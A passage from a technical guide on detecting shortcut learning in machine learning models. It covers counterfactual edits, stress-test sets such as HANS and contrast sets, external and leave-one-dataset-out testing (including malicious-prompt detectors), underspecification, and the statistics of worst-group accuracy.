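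**Traces of editing.** An image editor usually regenerates the whole picture, so the classifier may react to slight changes throughout the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this with a "no-op" edit, which gives the same editor the same image and an instruction to preserve its content. On 500 images, removing an object shifted the model's answer probabilities more than the no-op did, by an average of 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.042 to 0.081).

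A no-op doesn't reproduce every trace of editing, because the editor never has to fill in a removed area. To account for those traces, the auditor can make an edit of equal size that leaves the signal intact, such as painting over a patch of grass as large as the tag. Suppose this control shifts the ten horse photographs from earlier by −3, 0, −5, −2, +1, −4, −1, −3, −1 and −2 points. Subtracting these from the original shifts leaves a mean of −8 points, with an interval from −11.7 to −4.3. The tag still matters, but a fifth of the original shift came from the editing itself. In text, the auditor can reword a different part of the sentence by about as many words. Ravuru and Srivastava report no control of this kind, so some of their shifts may come from GPT-4o's rewriting.

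**Unnatural inputs.** Four seconds of silence is much longer than the pauses in the speech detectors' training data, and a model may behave oddly on such unfamiliar input. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with several lengths of silence, including some within the normal range. If half a second of silence produces a smaller shift in the same direction, reliance on silence is a more convincing explanation than unfamiliarity. Testers can also try several replacements for the tag, such as grass, sky and a blur. A shift that occurs with only one of them probably comes from the replacement rather than from the tag's removal.

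Preprocessing after the edit can cause the same problem. Rubio and colleagues describe adjusting recordings to about four seconds. If they did this after padding the recordings, the noise at the start would have pushed out nearly all the speech. That probably didn't happen, because the trimmed detectors still worked on padded recordings, but an auditor should inspect the input that reaches the model.

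When an example contained several of the patterns, UNMASK by default removed them together and credited the whole shift in the model's output to each one. A stricter test on CivilComments removed one pattern at a time and kept the others. Under this test, BERT's reliance on interjections was no longer significant (p = 0.068), but the other nine patterns still passed. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the joint shift as an upper limit on each pattern's own effect, but it isn't one if the effects of two patterns partly cancel.

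Single edits can mislead too, if one signal can stand in for another. To separate the effects, the auditor needs all four versions of each image. These are made-up probabilities of "horse":

| | Hurdle present | Hurdle removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tag present | 90% | 86% |
| Tag removed | 85% | 40% |

Removing only the tag lowers the score by 5 points and removing only the hurdle lowers it by 4, so either test alone suggests little reliance. Removing both lowers it by 50. The model needs one of the two signals and it hardly matters which, so a repair that targeted only the tag would leave it dependent on the hurdle.

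The same redundancy can occur inside a network, which makes it risky to delete a signal from the activations instead of the input. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that large image models encode a concept along several directions, so removing one does not eliminate it. An auditor who deleted a single direction and saw no change in the model's output could wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on the signal.

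## Testing on data where the signal and the label come apart

Editing one signal at a time shows whether a model responds to it. To measure how often the model is wrong without that signal's help, auditors can use a *stress-test set*, a dataset in which the signal no longer predicts the label. The untagged horses and tagged non-horses from the earlier example form such a set, and the tag-only classifier scored 0% on it. Auditors can build a stress-test set or collect data from a place where the association doesn't hold.

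### Word overlap and HANS

In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could label those correctly by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, without learning any grammar.

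Their stress-test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow. "The doctors visited the lawyer", for example, doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The set covers three versions of the rule:

- The hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order.
- The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, as when "The senator near the lawyer danced" comes with "The lawyer danced".
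- The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise, as when "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" comes with "The actor slept".

For each version, the researchers wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They used nouns and verbs that combine plausibly. When a template needed a particular kind of verb, they chose ones that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar vocabulary couldn't explain the failures.

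Four models of the time, including BERT, were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. It got 0% right on pairs that swapped subject and object.

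Near-perfect accuracy on one half and near-zero on the other means that the models answered "entailment" almost every time. If the sentences were merely hard for them, they would make mistakes on both halves. The overall average would be close to 50% and look like guessing, so an auditor should always report the halves separately.

HANS contains no pairs with low word overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, simple sentence pair would get the same scores. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits help to fill this gap for BERT, since reducing the overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. These older results show what the test can detect, but an auditor of a current language model would have to run it again.

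### Contrast sets

Templates take little effort to write, but the sentences they produce are all alike. Contrast sets start from real test examples. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had specialists edit test examples slightly, in ways that would usually change the correct answer. Unlike a counterfactual edit, a contrast set changes the label and keeps most of the signals. A model that relies on the unchanged signals will give its old answer, which is now wrong.

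The specialists, often the people who had made the datasets, did this for ten language datasets. They didn't use a model's mistakes to guide the changes, because that would have fitted the sets to the faults of one model. Most changes took one to three minutes each, or roughly 17 to 50 hours of work per 1,000 examples. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. These are five of the ten datasets:

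| Dataset | Original test | Contrast set | Original and all changed versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Quoref (who or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English (which word does a phrase belong to?) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

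The last row shows why it helps to score the versions together. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" modifies "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies "spaghetti". If the parser's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460). It actually got both right in 17.3% of pairs and exactly one right in about 76%. Since each sentence has only two plausible answers, the parser must usually have given the same answer before and after the change. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly chose between the verb and the noun without using the content of the phrase.

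A lower score could also mean that the new examples are harder. To check, researchers who had not written the changes answered at least 100 original questions and their changed versions on each of four datasets. On IMDb, their score fell 0.4 points on the changed versions, while the model's fell 9.6. On Quoref, their score fell 6.8 points and the model's fell 15.1, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop there.

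A contrast set can reveal that a model uses a wrong rule, but a good score doesn't confirm that the model uses the right one, because the set contains only a few of the possible changes to each example.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea of testing one behaviour at a time from software engineering. Their tool, CheckList, gives testers a list of abilities, such as handling negation or names, and suggests up to three kinds of test for each:

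- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for example, shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" describes a tool that makes hundreds of test cases by filling in the blanks in a template written by the tester. The paper reports tests from November 2019 on sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Changing a place name in a sentence altered their predictions in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of cases respectively. All three misclassified at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT misclassified 84.8% of these and RoBERTa 7.2%, although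 their accuracies on ordinary film-review data were close (92.7% and 94.8%).

Only the invariance test measures reliance directly. The "awful" sentences show that a model mishandles negation, probably because it relied on the word "awful", but other explanations are possible.

Some failures also come from the test's own assumptions. BERT and RoBERTa failed more than 95% of cases like "This aircraft is not private", where the expected answer was "neutral". The researchers counted a probability between one third and two thirds as neutral, but the models' training data had only positive and negative labels, so training had not taught them to produce such a value.

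CheckList seems to help people find problems. In a user study, practitioners who had it wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### The ImageNet backgrounds challenge

In photographs, the background often predicts the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) took ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and cut the objects out of their backgrounds. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions measures how much the model depends on the background's class.

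The results for two networks with the same design, ResNet-50, show why both versions are necessary:

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the two pasted versions | 6.0 points (as published) | 14.3 points |
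| Background only, object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The network trained on all of ImageNet lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds. Only 6 of these came from the background's class, and the other 14 came from cutting and pasting or from losing details of the original scene. An auditor who compared only the first and third rows would have overstated the network's reliance on the background's class more than threefold.

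The two networks were equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but one depended on the background's class more than twice as much as the other. The researchers checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explained this, and found no evidence for either. The difference was 6 to 14 points across all the networks they tested that were trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points across those trained on the nine classes.

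The study's best-known result is that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model output the background's class. This result is less useful for estimating damage because it is a worst case over many backgrounds, and ordinary users don't search for the one that fools the model. Still, a single insect background could be enough to make the model classify 52% of other objects as insects.

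### Withholding the evidence

The last row of the table comes from a different kind of test, in which the tester removes the evidence the model should need. Unlike the hypothesis-only baselines described earlier, this test uses the audited model instead of training a new one, so it shows whether that model can use the remaining input.

A model that scores near chance when the object is covered may still rely on the background when the object is visible. EfficientNet-B0, another network trained on ImageNet, scored 11.9% with the object covered, while guessing among nine classes would score 11%. Yet it lost 11.9 points when pasted objects got random backgrounds, twice as much as the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which had scored higher on backgrounds alone. A background may be too weak a signal to determine the answer by itself but still change it when an object is present.

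The same test suits multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions about medical scans right, and 60% when the tester withholds the scans. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions from the text and guesses the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.60, \qquad k \approx 0.47$$

So the model can answer nearly half of the questions without seeing a scan, and the 80% is a poor measure of how well it reads scans. The text might give the patient's age and symptoms, which are legitimate evidence, or the wrong options might be implausible. The model may also have memorised the questions. It may still use a scan when it has one, and the extra 20 points suggest that it sometimes does. If a model declines to answer because the scan is missing, the tester should record that separately, since declining is often the right response.

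Two further changes help separate these explanations. Shuffling the options tests whether the model depends on their order. If accuracy falls, the model may have memorised that the answer to a certain question is "C". Replacing the scan with one that makes a different option correct tests whether the model's answer depends on the scan. A model that keeps choosing the old option is probably following the text. If it moves to a third option, it may have used the new scan but misread it. The new scan has to fit the rest of the question. A scan of an elderly man next to a description of a young woman gives the model conflicting evidence, and there may be no correct answer.

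### X-rays from other hospitals

Constructed test sets can isolate one signal, but they may not resemble any data the model will receive in use. Data from a new place are realistic but differ from the training data in many ways at once.

The pneumonia detector described earlier is an example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built and tested it with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the detector, a neural network, on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

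They traced the fall to differences between the hospitals. A network trained to identify which hospital a scan came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and 1.2% of the NIH's, and Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of all the scans with pneumonia and 20% of those without.

A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, and ignores the lungs, does well on such data. With ties counting as half, its AUC works out as

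$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.91 - 0.20}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for it on their test set.

The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either. Its score of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined scans was high largely because it could tell the hospitals apart, which gave it no advantage when all the scans came from Indiana. A developer could have found this without outside data by scoring each hospital's scans separately.

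To test the explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When the rate was 9% at one and 1% at the other, its internal score rose but its Indiana score didn't. This is the best evidence in the study, because the training sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

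The problem remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), warns that one scanner may be used for intensive care patients and another for outpatients, so which scanner took the image can predict the disease.

### Why a fall in accuracy doesn't prove reliance

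A model's accuracy can fall at a new hospital even if it uses no unintended signal, because the mix of severe and mild cases can differ. Suppose a model uses only the lungs, and is right on 98% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. If 90% of cases are severe at the old hospital and 50% at the new one, its accuracy falls from 96.2% to 89%.

The hospitals in the pneumonia study differed in similar ways. The average age of patients was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Curators labeled the Indiana data by reading the reports, while software processed the reports to produce labels at the other two. If one procedure makes more mistakes, the model's measured accuracy will be lower where it was used, even if the model does equally well.

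DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, considered some of these other explanations. They copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors, which were trained on positive and negative scans from different sources. In their first dataset, the 408 positive scans came mostly from figures in scientific publications and the negative ones from the NIH. A scan's source therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, and a detector could use any difference between the sources, such as an arrow that a journal had added.

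The detector did well on new scans from the same sources but lost half its performance on scans from Valencia, Spain. When the researchers trained on the Valencia scans and tested on the first dataset, performance fell again, even though the Valencia scans all came from one region.

To test whether performance fell because published scans show more obvious disease, the researchers counted Valencia scans as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance still fell. Simpler models did no better, so network size wasn't the cause either.

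They then edited the scans' left/right markers, which had a different style in each source. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative scan moved the prediction in the expected direction, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Together with the fall in performance, this is good evidence that the detector relied on the markers, though it doesn't show how much of the fall that reliance caused.

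An external test can also miss reliance on an unintended signal if that signal still predicts the label in the new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have the disease in both, a model that uses sex will keep some of the accuracy it gained by doing so. They conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the detector's performance. That share is hard to establish because they didn't measure how much each signal contributed, but an external test can miss reliance whatever the share is.

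### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers who train on several datasets can use leave-one-dataset-out testing to simulate data from a new place. They train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat until each dataset has been the test set.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or instructions hidden in an email that an AI system will read. The benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, and two of them were merged for testing. The classifiers were simple linear models that took a language model's internal activations as input. Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples at random, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing:

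| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The results behind these averages varied widely across datasets and models. The Llama classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard. When InjecAgent was the dataset left out, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the classifier based on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

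The gap may exist partly because 11 of the 17 datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from sparse autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was also 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the single-class datasets can't fully explain it.

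To find features tied to particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w_j, with its weight when dataset i was missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.8 without an email dataset and 0.3 without a dataset of computer code. Its retention r_j is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depended on the code dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% for Llama and 44% for Gemma had a retention below 0.5. The share depends heavily on this cut-off, and ranged from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moved from 0.3 to 0.7.

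These shares don't measure how much of the gap the features caused. Removing the 14 suspect features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the suspect features caused the gap.

Leaving out a dataset may also remove most examples of one type of attack, so some of the drop in AUC could come from the attack being new. The AUC with a dataset left out pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. Their scales may differ, which could lower the AUC even if each classifier ranked its own prompts well. Datasets built by similar methods can also share a signal. Leaving out only one of them would then miss a classifier's reliance on that signal, just as the external tests could miss reliance on sex.

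### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Copies of one model can generalize differently even when they are fine-tuned on the same data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only random choices such as the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful models as using syntax, and the others as treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

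D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this is a general problem. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. When models trained in the same way have different faults, misleading associations in the data are unlikely to be the only cause. The held-out scores didn't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, so chance determined which one each model learned.

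In one experiment, the researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in some of their random starting weights. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set had 287 images and the ordinary set had 3,712, and smaller sets produce more variation by chance. The researchers accounted for this and still found more variation on the new-camera set (p = 0.007).

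In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Models with nearly the same score on ordinary images can therefore differ much more under stress, although pixelation isn't an unintended signal.

Some differences between runs are due only to which examples are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of the variation between runs came from the particular examples in the test. A range of 66 points on 1,000 HANS pairs is far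 too large to explain this way, but a gap of one or two points on a small stress-test set could easily be noise.

An audit result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If developers retrain it, even with the same code and data, they should repeat the stress tests. They can also train several copies and keep the one that scores best on these tests, but they then need fresh test data to measure its performance, because its top score will be partly due to luck.

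### Signals the builders did not think of

A stress-test set covers only the signals its builders thought of. HANS would not reveal that a model relies on the word "never", nor would the backgrounds challenge reveal reliance on a hospital tag. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 versions of BERT on HANS and several other language stress tests, and the rank correlations between HANS and the others were between about −0.1 and 0.2. Even a test that also targeted word overlap had a correlation with HANS of about 0.2 or less.

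Data from new places can expose signals that nobody thought of, but only those that change there.

Published test sets can also enter the training data of later models. McCoy and colleagues showed that adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. This is a useful repair, but it means a high score may come from having learned the 30 HANS templates. An auditor can write new templates for the same signal, keep them private, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much better on the published set than on an equally difficult new one, it has probably learned the published templates.

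## Measuring accuracy by group

Once an auditor has confirmed that the model relies on a particular signal, the developer will want to know how many mistakes this causes and on which inputs. If every test example has a label for both the signal and the class, the auditor can split the test set into groups by these labels and compute the model's accuracy on each group.

### Three summaries of one table

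Suppose a horse classifier that relies partly on the photographer's tag gets these results on 1,000 test images with the same tag pattern as before:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horses | 475 | 456 | 96% |
| Untagged horses | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Tagged non-horses | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Untagged non-horses | 475 | 437 | 92% |

*Average accuracy* counts every image equally, and here it is 928 out of 1,000, or 92.8%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column, 60%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of that column, 82%. If a_g is the accuracy on group g, q_g is the group's share of the test set and m is the number of groups, then

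$$\text{average} = \sum_g q_g a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_g a_g, \qquad \text{balanced} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_g a_g$$

Many software packages use "balanced accuracy" to mean the average accuracy over classes instead of groups. The classifier above is right on 94.2% of horses and 91.4% of other images, so its balanced accuracy over classes is 92.8%. This equals its average accuracy and does not reveal the classifier's reliance on the tag. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by using the term "group balanced accuracy".

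Each summary predicts accuracy after release under a different assumption. The average is right if the four groups keep their present shares, and balanced accuracy is right if they become equally common. Worst-group accuracy is a lower limit for any mix of the groups, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. This limit assumes that the images within each group stay the same. If the untagged horses after release are smaller or blurrier than those in the test set, accuracy on them could fall below 60%.

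### Waterbirds and CivilComments

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, now a standard benchmark for this problem, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

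They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is the label and gender is the signal, and MNLI, with negation words as the signal. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, gave these test results:

| Dataset | Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
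| MNLI | BERT | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a model that gets 40% of them wrong in held-out data with the same proportions loses only about half a point of average accuracy. The same models were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples of every group, so an auditor who compared groups on the training data would have found almost no gap.

These results are several years old, and stronger pretrained models often do better. *$A^2$* (2026) reports 88.7% average and 72.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the smallest version of DINOv2, compared with 97.8% and 92.8% for the largest. On MNLI, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found much higher worst-group accuracy with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model, than with BERT.

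A good pretrained model doesn't remove the problem when the association is stronger. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% on the standard Waterbirds dataset, but only 18.7% when every training bird was on its usual background.

Averages from different papers may not be comparable. Sagawa and colleagues split each class equally between the two backgrounds in the test set to get more examples of the rare groups, then computed the average by weighting each group by its share of the training data. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, the average fell from 87.5% to 63.1% along with the worst group's accuracy. That drop would be very odd in an average that gave nearly all the weight to birds on their usual backgrounds, so this is probably an unweighted average over the balanced test set. Publishing the accuracy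 and size of every group would let readers compute whichever average they need.

The other common benchmark is the version of CivilComments in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data. It has 450,000 online comments, which crowdworkers marked for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities. There are 16 groups, one of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments for each identity. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. Accuracy on the whole dataset can therefore be lower than the lowest of the 16 group accuracies.

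Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model was 92.6% accurate on average but 59.0% accurate on its worst group. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier was only 44.0% accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. Choosing a model by its average accuracy can lead to even lower worst-group accuracy. Among the methods that *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared on this dataset, ordinary training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

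### How uncertain a small group's accuracy is

The group that matters most is often the one with the fewest examples. Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 untagged horses right. The usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

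Here p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of examples and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of 84%. With 180 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

Comparing two groups takes more data, since both accuracies are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at a significance threshold of 0.05, the auditor needs roughly

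$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 196$$

examples in each group. With 20 in each, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 14%. A five-point gap, from 90% to 85%, takes about 680 per group. If one group is so large that its accuracy is almost exact, the other needs roughly 90 to 130 examples for the ten-point gap, depending on the test.

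Untagged horses make up 2.5% of the images in the table, so a random test set would need about 7,800 images to include 196 of them. It's usually easier to search for untagged horses, then reweight the groups to estimate average accuracy. When researchers can't produce more examples of a rare group, they can avoid using most of the existing ones for training. Sagawa and colleagues kept half of their combined MNLI data for validation and testing for this reason.

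### Why the lowest of many scores is too low

A worst-group score has a further problem, because the group with the lowest measured accuracy has probably been unlucky as well as difficult. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on every group, and each group has the same number of test examples. The expected lowest score is:

| Number of groups | 20 examples per group | 200 examples per group |
|---|---|---|
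| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 83% | 88% |
| 16 | 77% | 86% |
| 100 | 70% | 84% |

With 16 groups of 20, an auditor would typically find a 13-point gap between the average and the worst group even if the model were equally accurate on all of them. Small groups are common in practice. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) divided a diabetes dataset by combinations of patient attributes, and almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people.

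The difference between the best and worst groups is too large for the same reason. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six common measures of disparity exaggerated the true differences. Their correction uses the variance of accuracy across groups and subtracts the part expected from sampling:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

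Y_k is the measured accuracy of group k, Ȳ is the mean of Y_k over the K groups, and σ̂_k is the standard error of Y_k. For groups of 20 examples with a true accuracy of 90%, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of 6.7 points in measured accuracy, so a spread of that size is not evidence that the groups' true accuracies differ.

Resampling the test data, the usual way to get a confidence interval, adds more sampling noise. When the simulated groups had equal accuracy, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. With a second correction, the intervals contained the true variance at least 93% of the time in all four scenarios.

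The corrected variance doesn't identify the worst group or estimate its accuracy. To do that, the auditor can find the group with the lowest accuracy on half the test data, then measure that group's accuracy on the other half. The second measurement is an unbiased estimate of that group's accuracy, although another group may be worse.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, suggest averaging the three lowest group accuracies when developers compare models on many groups. With 64 groups, choosing models this way raised worst-group accuracy on new data for five of six image datasets, though some gains were small compared with their uncertainty. This average is steadier than the minimum, but it still underestimates accuracy in those three groups.

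Comparing confidence limits with a required accuracy helps with a release decision. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) computes an upper and a lower limit for each group, then takes the lowest of each. If the lowest lower limit is above the requirement, there is good evidence that every group passes. If the lowest upper limit is below it, some group probably fails, but this conclusion needs a correction for multiple tests because, with enough groups, one will miss the requirement by chance. The first conclusion needs no correction because every group has to pass its own test.

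### When a low score has another cause

A real gap between groups doesn't prove that the model relies on the signal, because the low-scoring group may contain harder examples or more labelling errors. If 10% of a group's labels are wrong, a perfect model will score 90% on it. Waterbirds has labelling errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a corrected version. The paper also reports that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within Waterbirds' minority groups was changed, although the link between background and label stayed the same.

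Comparing groups with the same label rules out label frequency as the cause of an accuracy gap. Waterbirds are much rarer than landbirds in the dataset, so a model might do badly on all of them. But if it gets 60% of waterbirds right on land and 95% on water, their rarity can't explain the difference. The *meval* toolbox (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) instead compares each group with the examples that differ from it in every defining attribute. If an auditor used label and tag as the attributes, the toolbox would compare untagged horses with tagged non-horses. A tag-reliant classifier tends to get both groups wrong, so this comparison could miss the reliance.

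Differences can also come from the decision threshold. Sutariya and Petersen trained a classifier to detect malignant skin lesions and found that its accuracy varied between groups of patients, apparently because malignancy was more common in some groups. The AUROC within each group did not differ significantly. They found a similar pattern in chest X-rays, where racial groups differed in how often the model reported "no finding" for patients who had one, but not in AUROC.

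However, equal AUROCs don't rule out reliance. If a model added the same amount to the score of every tagged image, the ranking among those images would stay the same, and so would their AUROC, but the tag would still push some non-horses over the threshold.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

The causes are especially hard to separate for an attribute such as a patient's age, which nobody can edit out of an X-ray and which is a legitimate risk factor for many diseases. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, vary the attribute's presence inside the model instead. If the model's use of age causes the performance gap, the gap should change as the model encodes age more or less strongly. Their test has five steps:

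1. Add a second output to the network that predicts age, and train it together with the diagnosis. A positive multiplier on its training signal makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less.
2. Train many versions. Brown and colleagues used 25 multipliers with five random seeds each, for a total of 125 models.
3. Freeze each model's shared layers, train a linear predictor of age on their output, and record its average error in years. A small error means strong encoding.
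4. Measure how each model's true positive and false positive rates change with age. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each and averaged the absolute slopes, a measure they call separation.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the separation across the models, leaving out those with poor diagnostic accuracy. A negative correlation means that models with less information about age have smaller gaps.

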